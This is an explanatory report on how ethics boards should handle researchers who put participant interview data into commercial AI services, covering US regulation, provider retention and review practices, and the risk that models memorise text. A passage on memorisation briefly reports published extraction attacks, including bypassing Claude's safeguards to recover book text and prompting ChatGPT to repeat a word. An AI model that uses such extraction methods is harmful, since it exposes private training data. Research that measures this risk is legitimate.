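# Ethics review when researchers enter participant data into commercial AI models

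## How ethics boards review research, and where commercial AI enters

In the United States, research with people usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it starts. An IRB is a committee, normally at the researcher's university or hospital, that reads the study plan and judges whether it protects the participants. Other countries usually call this a research ethics committee, and the term "ethics board" covers both.

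Ethics boards have long dealt with researchers who hire transcribers or share files with colleagues. Commercial AI models raise a new version of the same problem. Researchers now use them to transcribe recordings, sort interview passages by theme and summarise what participants said. To do this, they have to send the data to the company that runs the model (the provider), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Depending on the account's terms, the provider may keep a copy, let staff read it or train later models on it. Participants may not have agreed to any of this.

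In a hypothetical study, a researcher interviews twenty nurses at one hospital about medication errors they have made or seen. The consent form promises confidentiality and does not mention AI. The researcher then wants to use a commercial model to code the transcripts, which would take weeks by hand. Coding means attaching short labels to passages, such as "interrupted while preparing a dose" or "afraid to report", to find themes across the interviews.

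### The Common Rule and its definitions

US boards work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation that applies to research a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities have policies that hold their other studies to similar standards. The rule dates from 1991 and changed little until a major revision in 2017, according to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised rule contains no provision on AI. Researchers had to comply with it from January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed a further revision.

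The government publishes the current text online in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The regulation requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. The board may invite outside experts, for instance in data security, but they cannot vote. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve a study without the board's approval.

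The rule applies to a study only if it is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and involves a human subject. A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator obtains information about that person through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Even without contact, a living person is a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them.

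Private information covers behaviour in settings where people reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It also covers facts that people give for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as those in a medical record. Under the eCFR text, such information is identifiable if the investigator knows or could readily find out whom it concerns, or if the person's identity is attached to it.

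The researcher's conversations with the nurses are enough to make the nurses human subjects, even if the transcripts omit their names or the researcher deletes the names later. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the rule does not cover research on private information that is not identifiable, so it would not apply to a second researcher who received only non-identifiable transcripts for a separate project.

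The definition depends on whether the investigator can readily work out who a participant is. It does not mention what a provider could work out, or what a model could infer by combining scattered details. Some boards have widened the test. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects*, guidance from May 2025, requires approval for AI-assisted analysis if either the researcher or the AI could identify someone from the data. It also counts "unique stories or experiences" as identifiers, which could include a nurse's account of one disastrous night shift, even with every name removed.

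### What a board must find before it approves

Before approving a study, a board must find that it meets all the criteria listed in the eCFR text, several of which bear on AI. The study must minimise risks by using procedures that fit a sound design and do not expose people to unnecessary risk. Any remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. The researcher must seek informed consent unless the board waives it. "When appropriate", the plan must also contain adequate provisions to protect participants' privacy and keep data confidential.

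The word "unnecessarily" raises a difficulty for the nurse study. If two human coders or a model on the university's own hardware (a local model) could find the same themes, the board can reasonably ask why the outside service needs another copy of the transcripts. That would be easy to justify for two thousand interviews, but for twenty the service saves some weeks of work. "Adequate" is harder to interpret because the rule doesn't define it and leaves its meaning to HHS guidance and each board's judgement.

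When seeking consent, researchers must give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, including the foreseeable risks and the extent to which records that identify them will stay confidential. A board may waive consent only if, among other conditions, the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the level of daily life or a routine examination. A researcher who plans to interview twenty nurses would struggle to show that the study needs a waiver, because she could ask each nurse for consent at the interview.

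Boards need to distinguish privacy, confidentiality and data security, though the terms overlap in ordinary speech. Privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. A nurse exercises it, for example, by agreeing to talk at home but not on the ward. Confidentiality concerns how information is treated after someone has shared it in trust. UC Irvine's *Privacy and Confidentiality* summarizes the difference: "Privacy is about people. Confidentiality is about data." Data security means the technical and procedural measures, such as passwords and encryption, that keep unauthorized people from accessing the data.

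*Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) points out that no security measure can stop an invasion of privacy by people who are authorized to see the record. An AI provider could encrypt every transcript and suffer no break-in, yet still let its own reviewers read the nurses' accounts because its terms allow it. The researcher would then have broken a promise, unless the nurses knew about those reviewers when they agreed to talk. UC Irvine requires researchers to tell participants which parties will or may have access to their data, and a provider seems to be one of those parties.

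### Levels of review

Not every study goes before the whole committee. The level of review depends mainly on how much harm disclosure could do and whether the researcher's records identify anyone.

| Level | Who reviews | When an interview study qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nobody on the board, as far as the rule requires | The records do not readily reveal who spoke, or disclosure would not reasonably risk liability or damage a participant's finances, employability, education or reputation |
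| Exempt with limited review | The chair or an experienced member, who checks the provisions for privacy and confidentiality | The records do readily reveal who spoke |
| Expedited | The chair or an experienced member, who applies all the approval criteria | The study carries minimal risk and uses only methods on a federal list |
| Full | The board at a meeting, by majority vote | The study is not exempt and carries more than minimal risk, or a reviewer believes the board should refuse it |

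The federal list (HHS, 1998) includes interviews and recordings made for research. It also bars boards from using the expedited procedure where identifying participants could reasonably expose them to liability or damage their employability or reputation, unless protections reduce the risks from a breach of confidentiality to minimal. This restriction closely fits the nurses' case.

A nurse who admits a serious drug error could lose their job, so the researcher cannot claim exemption on the ground that disclosure would be harmless. The study might still be exempt with limited review, or go through expedited review if the protections are good enough. In both cases a single reviewer may decide, and the decision depends largely on whether the confidentiality measures work. Sending the transcripts to an AI provider changes those measures, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the provider cannot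 properly assess them.

Exemption also leaves a gap. A researcher who kept only anonymous notes of the interviews could qualify for it without any board member examining confidentiality, and in that case the rule would not require anyone to examine the AI service either.

### Why an older approval may not cover AI

A plan that a board approved in 2021 might describe the analysis in one line, such as "The research team will code the transcripts." Having a model do the coding changes the approved research. The eCFR text requires researchers to report proposed changes and wait for approval, unless they must act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* explicitly applies this requirement to AI, so researchers need an approved amendment before they change how a study uses it.

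They get few reminders to file one. The revised rule does not require boards to re-examine expedited or limited-review studies each year, though boards may choose to. Even a study reviewed by the full board can stop receiving yearly review once only data analysis remains, which is when a researcher is most likely to use an AI model.

Universities have been late to add AI to their ethics application forms. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) announced a pilot AI form to accompany new applications and changes that add AI to existing studies. University of Michigan boards added AI questions to their application only in May 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026) now requires researchers to disclose AI use with participants or their data. No one knows how many older studies have added an AI step without an amendment. An interviewee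 in the trade article *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* thought institutions would not really know the extent of AI use until disclosure became compulsory.

### How participant data reach a provider

The most deliberate way to enter participant data into a commercial model is to paste a passage into a chat window, or upload whole files, and ask for themes. UW-La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* (August 2025) includes the case of a researcher who submits answers to open-ended survey questions for a summary. In Michigan State University's *Navigating the IRB Process for Generative AI Research* (2025), a researcher describes a similar plan. The first draft of the application stated only that ChatGPT would identify themes in survey responses. The revised version described ChatGPT as a third-party tool and said the responses would be anonymised before they were entered.

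Researchers with many transcripts may instead write a short program that sends each one, along with the coding instructions, to the model through an API (an interface for software). The program stores the labels the model returns. If the researchers rewrite the instructions, they usually have to send the transcripts again.

Transcription happens earlier and exposes more, because a speech-to-text service, or a meeting assistant that joins a video call, receives the voice itself and every name the nurse mentions before the researcher can remove anything. In *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), the University of Colorado Colorado Springs says researchers should tell participants where the recordings will be stored and for how long, how they will be protected, and whether anyone will use them to train future models. NC State University treats transcription tools as integral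 to human research and has cleared its licensed Zoom service and Fireflies AI for highly sensitive data.

Participant data can also reach a commercial model without the researcher deciding to use AI. Software companies have added AI features to survey platforms and interview-coding programs, and clicking a "summarise" button may pass text from the software company to a separate model provider. A researcher who has used the same program for ten years may not think of it as an AI tool. NC State University requires a security assessment even for existing tools that have gained AI capabilities, and its guidance has researchers find out where the data go, where the company stores and processes them, and what agreement governs their use there.

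The newest route is through AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using other programs. The University of Michigan already lists agentic AI among the types a study might use. If the researcher gives an agent access to the project folder and asks for a table of themes, the agent may open any file in the folder, including the one that links code numbers to nurses' names, and send the contents to the provider.

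Ethics boards treat AI differently when researchers use it only to edit prose or fix code and enter no participant data. The University of Michigan separates "supporting tasks", such as drafting documents, from the analysis of research data, and researchers who use AI only for supporting tasks tick a box to say so. At NC State University, a researcher who uses AI to outline a study design still needs approval for the study but has to tell the board very little about the AI. The distinction depends on what the researcher enters, and it is easy to enter participant data by accident. A request to fix a broken script may include rows of real data, and a paragraph of results sent for editing may quote a nurse at length.

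### Who could be harmed

*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney, 2024) is a real study similar to the invented one. In 2022 the researchers interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital about medical errors. They transcribed the recordings with an AI program and checked the transcripts against the audio. The interviews centred on RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse who promptly reported her own fatal medication error. Her hospital fired her eight days later, and in March 2022 a jury found her guilty of two felonies. Some of the nurses interviewed described being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported them.

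The fear is common beyond this small sample of eight volunteers. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies, none American, and found nurses who feared discipline, legal action, job loss and blame from coworkers if they reported incidents. Those studies concern official incident reports, not research interviews, but a leaked transcript could bring a nurse to the attention of the same managers without the credit for having come forward. The criminal risk varies by state. Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional errors in 2024, but this does not stop an employer from dismissing them.

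A transcript can harm the speaker only if someone with a copy recognises them and has a reason to act. A stranger at an AI company will rarely meet either condition. The nurses' managers could meet both if the text reached them through a breach, a lawsuit or an account that the hospital administers. Within one hospital, a few details are enough to identify a nurse. Dekeseredy and colleagues labelled quotations by specialty and years of experience, as such papers commonly do, and their eight nurses came from seven specialties. A full transcript adds the drug and the ward, and often the date.

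The transcripts mention colleagues and patients who never met the researcher. One nurse in the same study mentioned coworkers who almost lost their jobs over surgery at the wrong site. Another recalled going to give amoxicillin to a child who was allergic to it. A colleague could face discipline for an error someone else disclosed, a patient's medical details could circulate, or a family could learn of a mistake from a leak. The twenty nurses cannot consent for any of these people.

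Boards describe the position of such third parties differently. The University of Washington's *third party subjects* counts them as human subjects when researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, except in research under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. The University of Toledo lists people whom an interviewee reports on as non-subjects. But its guidance interprets only the intervention and interaction part of the definition of a human subject, so the two universities may disagree less than they seem to. In any case, the Common Rule does not cover a patient who died of the error, because a human subject must be living. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2021) held a workshop on how research affects third parties who do not meet the definition.

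### Four views and three disputed questions

Ethics boards, universities and scholars would answer the nurse researcher in four ways. Some would keep participant data out of outside AI services. Others accept a service that the institution has approved and holds under contract. A third group thinks de-identified data carry little risk, and a fourth would decide by whether the participants have agreed. They disagree about whether providers' terms protect data for the life of a study, whether removing identifiers still protects people, and whether the board, the security office or the researcher should do the checking.

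## What AI providers do with the data they receive

To weigh those views, a board needs to know where a transcript goes once the researcher has entered it. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025) used a local model on a personal computer to analyse an interview with an operating-room nurse that ran to 9,262 words without the interviewer's questions. If the researcher in the hypothetical study instead enters a similar transcript into a commercial service, the provider will process it, screen it for misuse and usually store it.

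### Transmission and processing

The researcher's browser or program encrypts the transcript and sends it over the internet. Companies along the route can normally tell that data are moving but cannot read the words. The provider or a subcontractor decrypts the text. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt it when API customers choose American or European processing.

Software next splits the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as numbers. The model uses billions of parameters, whose values were fixed during training, to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list of codes is complete.

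This process is called inference, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. If the researcher opens a new chat the next day and asks about the nurse, the model can answer only if other software has kept the text and supplies it again. Inference usually takes seconds or minutes, and nobody at the provider needs to see the transcript during it. OpenAI may keep some encrypted intermediate calculations on the machine for up to 24 hours so that it doesn't have to redo them for a similar request.

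European and British researchers may also need to know where a provider stores and processes data. OpenAI lets approved API customers choose a region. It can store and process their content in Europe, but it offers only storage in the United Kingdom, so it may process a British study's transcripts abroad.

### Storage, logs and safety screening

Participant data is exposed mostly through copies the provider keeps outside the model. A chat service saves each conversation so the user can return to it, and anyone who can sign in to the researcher's account can read it.

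When a researcher uses an API, whether and how long the provider stores her data depends on which function her program calls. OpenAI keeps no copy of a recording sent to its transcription function. If she uploads the finished transcript as a file, OpenAI stores it until she deletes it or it reaches a preset expiry date. OpenAI's Responses function, which generates text, stores the result for at least 30 days unless the program switches storage off. For storage at OpenAI, uploading the transcript is therefore riskier than sending the voice recording for transcription, which researchers may not expect.

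Providers also keep logs to detect misuse. OpenAI's API logs may contain the prompt, the response and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably needed to protect its services or other people from harm.

A classifier could flag a transcript about medication errors, because a nurse may describe exactly how much of a named drug killed a patient. Outsiders cannot tell how often classifiers flag harmless interviews, but a flag can greatly extend retention. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, on both personal accounts (*How long do you store my data?*) and business accounts (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). Studies of overdose, suicide or violence therefore run a higher risk of long retention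 than a study of shift patterns under the same contract.

Even unflagged chats take time to delete. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from the visible history immediately and from storage within 30 days. OpenAI also schedules deleted ChatGPT conversations for removal within 30 days, according to its retention policy as quoted by the security company Magic Mirror Security. Both companies can keep data longer to meet legal obligations. Litigants can seek whatever remains, as the New York Times did when it demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI.

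### How terms differ by type of account

An AI provider may treat the same transcript differently depending on which of its services the researcher uses. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it may train on chats from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts, the API, ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare.

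Google also treats personal and institutional accounts differently. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, whether Google trains its models on data from personal accounts depends on a setting called Keep Activity. For schools, businesses and public bodies that use its Workspace software, Google promises not to train generative models on their content, or let people review it, without permission.

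Anthropic's documents describe its default for training on consumer data in two ways. Its privacy policy, in a copy held by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms, allows training "unless you opt out", while a separate notice about training data refers to users who have opted in. A researcher would have to check the setting in her own account, even on a paid Pro or Max plan, because Anthropic counts these as consumer products. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

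| Account | Training by default | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Feedback can release a whole chat for training after an opt-out |
| OpenAI, institutional | No | Depends on the institution's settings | The institution can choose to share data |
| OpenAI, API | No | Logs for up to 30 days; uploaded files until deletion | Legal duties or safety needs can extend retention |
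| Google, consumer | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off | Chats that people have reviewed stay for up to three years |
| Google, institutional | No | 18 months in the Gemini app, unless administrators change it | Feedback may stay for up to 18 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | Depends on the account's setting | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years for training data | Two years for flagged chats, five for feedback |
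| Anthropic, institutional | No | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Two years for flagged chats, five for feedback |
| Anthropic, API | No | Up to 30 days | Same as institutional accounts; files stay longer |

Microsoft likewise trained on consumer Copilot chats in many countries unless users opted out, according to its 2025 documentation, but not on what organisations entered into the business version or into OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Under the 2025 terms for its Gemini API, Google could use content from the free tier outside Europe to improve its products and let reviewers read it, but it did not use content from the paid tier in this way. A doctoral student could therefore expose transcripts if she tests a program for coding them on the free tier before her university approves the paid one.

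A researcher can accidentally undo some of these protections by clicking a feedback button. If she has opted out of training on her personal ChatGPT account but clicks "thumbs down" because the model miscoded a passage, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If she submits feedback from a personal Google account with Keep Activity off, Google receives the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads. Trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

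API customers can also opt in to sharing data for training. OpenAI asks them to leave out sensitive or confidential information, and treats sharing as confirmation that they have the necessary permissions. A researcher who promised participants confidentiality could hardly confirm that.

An institutional account restricts what the provider can do with the data but gives the institution's administrators more control over it. In Workspace, administrators decide how long Gemini conversations are kept and can check logs of how staff use it. Google warns that people with work or school accounts may be unable to see how long their chats are kept. If the nurse researcher works for the hospital where she conducts the interviews, the transcripts may be stored on a system that the nurses' employer administers, even if the contract keeps them from Google's reviewers.

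### Zero data retention

Some customers can arrange for zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and responses once it has answered. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that its staff cannot review their content, except for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and the arrangement does not cover every function. OpenAI still stores content from uploaded files and batch jobs. A university could therefore have a zero-retention agreement while OpenAI stores the transcripts a researcher submits in these ways.

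Zero retention also makes it harder for providers to catch misuse. Software can detect some attacks, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic therefore began in June 2026 to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, a model available to any commercial customer. The rule also applies to customers who buy the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

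Anthropic doesn't let its staff read this stored material by default. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that only a small group of approved people can review it, for example after a classifier flags something, and that the company records each access in a log reviewers cannot alter. These controls are stronger than those of a typical consumer account, but someone outside the research team could still read a flagged interview.

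Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing ways to monitor use without holding readable content. Anthropic's system stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, Anthropic offers some eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time. OpenAI is testing a similar system, but reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. A board that reads "zero data retention" in an application should ask which model and which functions the researcher will use.

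### People who read the conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors look for faults in style, such as flattery or a chatbot writing as though it were human, and may read a whole conversation to find them. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

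Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that OpenAI uses a model, Privacy Filter, to remove personal information. OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A nurse's transcript is full of these identifiers. The filter should catch a name or phone number, but it may well leave "the only night nurse on the burns unit that Christmas".

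Removing the username doesn't protect the nurse either, because the username belongs to the researcher. Providers designed these protections for people who type about themselves. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before any review for training, and Google disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. But the details that identify a participant are in the text, which the reviewer has to read to judge the reply.

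OpenAI has not disputed the main facts, so there is little doubt that contractors read some ChatGPT conversations, but it is harder to judge how many. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they would cover 250,000 a week. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users above 900 million, so even if every conversation came from a different person, fewer than one user in 3,600 would have a chat read that week. The contractor numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, most transcripts entered into ChatGPT would probably never reach a reviewer. Cox did not report that any reviewer had read a research interview.

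Other companies also use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it does, and Constantin reports that human review covers only users who switch the setting on. Google tells consumers not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Turning off Keep Activity stops review for product improvement, but people may still read chats for safety reasons. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, reported that contractors at Meta said they repeatedly saw personal data in chatbot conversations, including phone numbers and email addresses.

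Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises consumers to be thoughtful about sharing health records and confidential documents. This is sensible advice for people deciding about their own records, but a researcher would be deciding for the nurse, who may not know there is a decision to make.

European law makes it harder to leave participants uninformed. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people about a transfer of their data before it happens. The court assessed this duty from the organisation's point of view, so it applies even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Constantin applies the ruling to OpenAI and its users. By the same reasoning, a European university that can still link transcripts to nurses would have to tell the nurses about the AI provider,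 even if the transcripts it sent identified them only by code number.

### Memory, shared links and connected services

Chat services increasingly carry information from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, stores short statements about the user and supplies them to the model in later chats. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of this feature called *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The researchers asked 80 users to donate their ChatGPT histories and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them.

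ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request to remember anything. The researchers classed 28% of entries as personal data under European law and 7% as special-category data, which includes health information. These percentages are shares of entries, so they do not show how many users were affected. Most entries were clearly based on what the user had typed, since 84% overlapped with the wording of the user's conversations.

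The study looked at what ChatGPT stored about its users, and nobody knows how the feature handles a pasted interview. It might record only that the user studies medication errors, but it could also save the hospital's name or attribute a nurse's experience to the researcher. Either detail could appear in an unrelated chat months later.

According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), human reviewers receive a summary of the user's memories along with the conversation. The summary may include past prompts, background details and possibly a location. If a researcher removed a hospital's name from a transcript, reviewers might still see it in the summary of her earlier chats. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat avoids this problem because OpenAI does not create memories from those chats or train on them.

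Whether sharing features expose participant data depends more on what the researcher does. If she sends a colleague a public link to a chat, anyone who obtains the link may be able to open the chat. Google's Canvas lets users build small apps inside Gemini, and the person who built an app can see whatever others enter into it. A student who builds an interview-coding app for classmates could end up holding all the participant data they enter.

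Connecting other services to an AI model can increase both the amount of data it receives and the number of companies that receive it. In Google Workspace, Gemini can draw on any relevant file the researcher has permission to open, so a question about themes in the transcripts might also bring in the consent forms. Outside services that a researcher connects to a personal Gemini account handle the data under their own policies, and Google warns that Gemini may share data with third parties unexpectedly. Similarly, when an OpenAI API request passes data to an outside company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

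Products from one company can also have different protections. Google's contract for health data covers the Gemini app but excludes Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, which researchers might choose because it answers questions about uploaded documents. An approval that names only "Gemini" would therefore be too vague for a board to rely on.

### Training and memorisation

Training, unlike inference, changes the model. The software hides the next token in a passage, has the model predict it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The finished model does not contain a searchable archive of the training text, but the adjustments allow it to reproduce the original wording of some passages, which is called memorisation.

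Researchers measure memorisation by trying to extract training text from a model. Carlini and colleagues (2023) set out a common test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave the model the opening tokens of a passage from its training data and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

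Chat services usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a passage that fails this test may still appear after many attempts. If each attempt produces the passage with probability *q*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts.

Repetition greatly increases memorisation because each appearance of a passage pushes the parameters towards the same wording. If a passage appears only once, later adjustments for other text tend to erase its effect. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Larger models also memorise more because they have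 more parameters in which to store particular wording. Carlini and colleagues found that they memorised two to five times as much as smaller models from the same family.

Researchers have shown that text used to train a language model can be extracted from it. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some included names and contact details that appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and obtained more than 10,000 passages of training text, mainly by asking the model to repeat a single word forever.

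More recent work has recovered much longer texts. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, could reproduce 50-token excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, each with at least a 50% chance of success. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial services with safeguards. They recovered 95.8% of the same book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1. Safeguards can therefore make extraction harder without removing what the model has memorised.

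### Could one transcript resurface?

These results are weak evidence about whether a model would memorise a private interview, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the internet, while a single transcript would be a tiny and unrepeated part of the training data. Models also cannot store most of the text they are trained on. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while Meta trained its model of that size on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text.

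An attacker would also need a prompt that retrieves the right passage. The standard test uses the passage's exact opening words, and someone who has those probably has the transcript already. A hospital manager could instead ask the model which nurse gave the wrong dose on a certain ward. The model might answer fluently, but the manager could not tell whether the answer was memorised or invented. Even an invented answer could harm a nurse if the manager believed it.

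However, a transcript may enter the training data more than once. If a researcher uses a consumer account with training switched on and sends the same transcript with ten versions of her coding instructions, she could add ten copies of it to the pool of possible training data. Providers can remove duplicates and filter out personal details, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they take steps to reduce personal information in training data. But outsiders can't check how well this works on interviews, because the companies don't publish the chats they train on.

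On this evidence, a model looks very unlikely to reproduce one nurse's transcript verbatim, although nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Storage and human reading expose her more directly. A stored copy is complete and searchable, and it sits under the researcher's account, which may reveal the hospital. A thief or an administrator could read it without any special technique. A human reviewer sees the passage in context, even if few transcripts ever reach one. An ethics board that asks only whether the provider trains on the data would therefore miss the likelier routes to disclosure.

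Training is worse than storage in one respect, which is that the provider cannot easily reverse it. Anthropic tells consumers that if they switch training off, it will stop using their chats for future training, but their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. If a nurse withdraws from a study a month after her interview, the researcher can delete the chat but cannot remove the interview from any model trained on it.

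## The case for keeping participant data out of outside AI services

On the strictest of the four views, the nurse researcher should not enter her transcripts into an outside AI service under any terms. Kassorla made an early case for this in 2024 in *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)*. Kassorla imagines a tired researcher with a stack of non-identifiable interviews from an exempt study, and advises against using AI even then.

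The argument rests on researchers' promise to keep participants' data confidential. Entering participants' words into a commercial model discloses those words to a company, and the researcher cannot reliably undo the disclosure. Sensitive data should therefore stay out of these models, whatever the company says about its safeguards.

### Promises, disclosure and deletion

Kassorla writes that even most exempt studies promise confidentiality, and that the list of people with access will not include a technology company. That is true of the nurse study, whose consent form doesn't mention AI. Still, such promises usually allow researchers to share data with helpers. Few nurses would feel betrayed if they learned that a typist who had signed a confidentiality agreement heard their recordings. The promise excludes an AI provider only if the provider differs from the typist in a way the nurses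 would care about.

One difference between an AI service and a typist is that the review board knew about the typist. Frostburg State University's *Generative AI Use Policy* warns that AI analysis shares information with a third party that nobody approved for the study. But a board can remove that difference by approving the provider, and Frostburg State lets researchers upload de-identified responses in situations its board has approved. Defenders of a stricter rule need to identify a problem that approval can't fix, and they usually cite the difficulty of deleting data.

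The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) requires users of this national archive to erase data with software that overwrites the files beyond recovery. The guide describes deletion to that standard as "impossible" once data have gone into an online tool. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), which covers a widely used collection of hospital records, warns that even services claiming zero data retention may fall short because of internal logging or caching.

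Providers delete most chats within about 30 days of a user's request, so calling deletion "impossible" is too strong if it means that the data never go away. But the researcher cannot carry out or check the deletion herself, and she has no control over exceptions such as flagged text.

Supporters of a ban argue that participants bear the risk of a leak while researchers get the benefit. The researcher saves weeks of work, but a nurse may lose her job if her transcript gets out. In their view, this imbalance justifies a ban even when the chance of a leak is small, though a small chance would not normally be enough.

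### University rules

In guidance dated April 2026, UC Irvine bars staff at its hospital system from entering protected health information (PHI) into external or consumer AI tools. PHI is identifiable health information covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The banned tools include ChatGPT and two tools aimed at doctors, DoxGPT and OpenEvidence. The university warns staff that a vendor's "HIPAA compliant" label does not mean a tool is approved, and it may treat the use of AI tools with PHI as a privacy incident.

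The hospital system's guidance makes exceptions that let staff use PHI in Abridge, within approved workflows for clinical notes, and in AI features built into Epic, the hospital's record system. According to the same guidance, the hospital system has no HIPAA-compliant language-model tools, which seems to contradict these exceptions unless it means general-purpose chatbots. The exceptions cover patient care and don't provide a tool that interview researchers could use to code transcripts.

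A nurse's transcript would contain protected health information (PHI) if it came from the hospital and described an identifiable patient. UC Irvine is strict about PHI but more flexible about other identifiable information about research participants, such as the nurses themselves. It raises a "red flag" for that information, which means the use might be allowed after specialists review it.

San Diego State University licenses Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and its *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* tells researchers to use only licensed platforms. But it forbids them to upload two classes of protected data to any AI platform. One includes protected health information, Social Security numbers and law enforcement records, and the other covers student records such as grades and test scores. A later passage on the same page makes the ban less clear by allowing sensitive participant data in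 public tools such as Claude if suitable agreements are in place.

These classes of data follow privacy law, which is a poor guide to how much harm a disclosure would cause. For example, the ban covers a student's statistics grade but might not cover a nurse's account of a fatal error once the researcher has removed the names and the patient's details.

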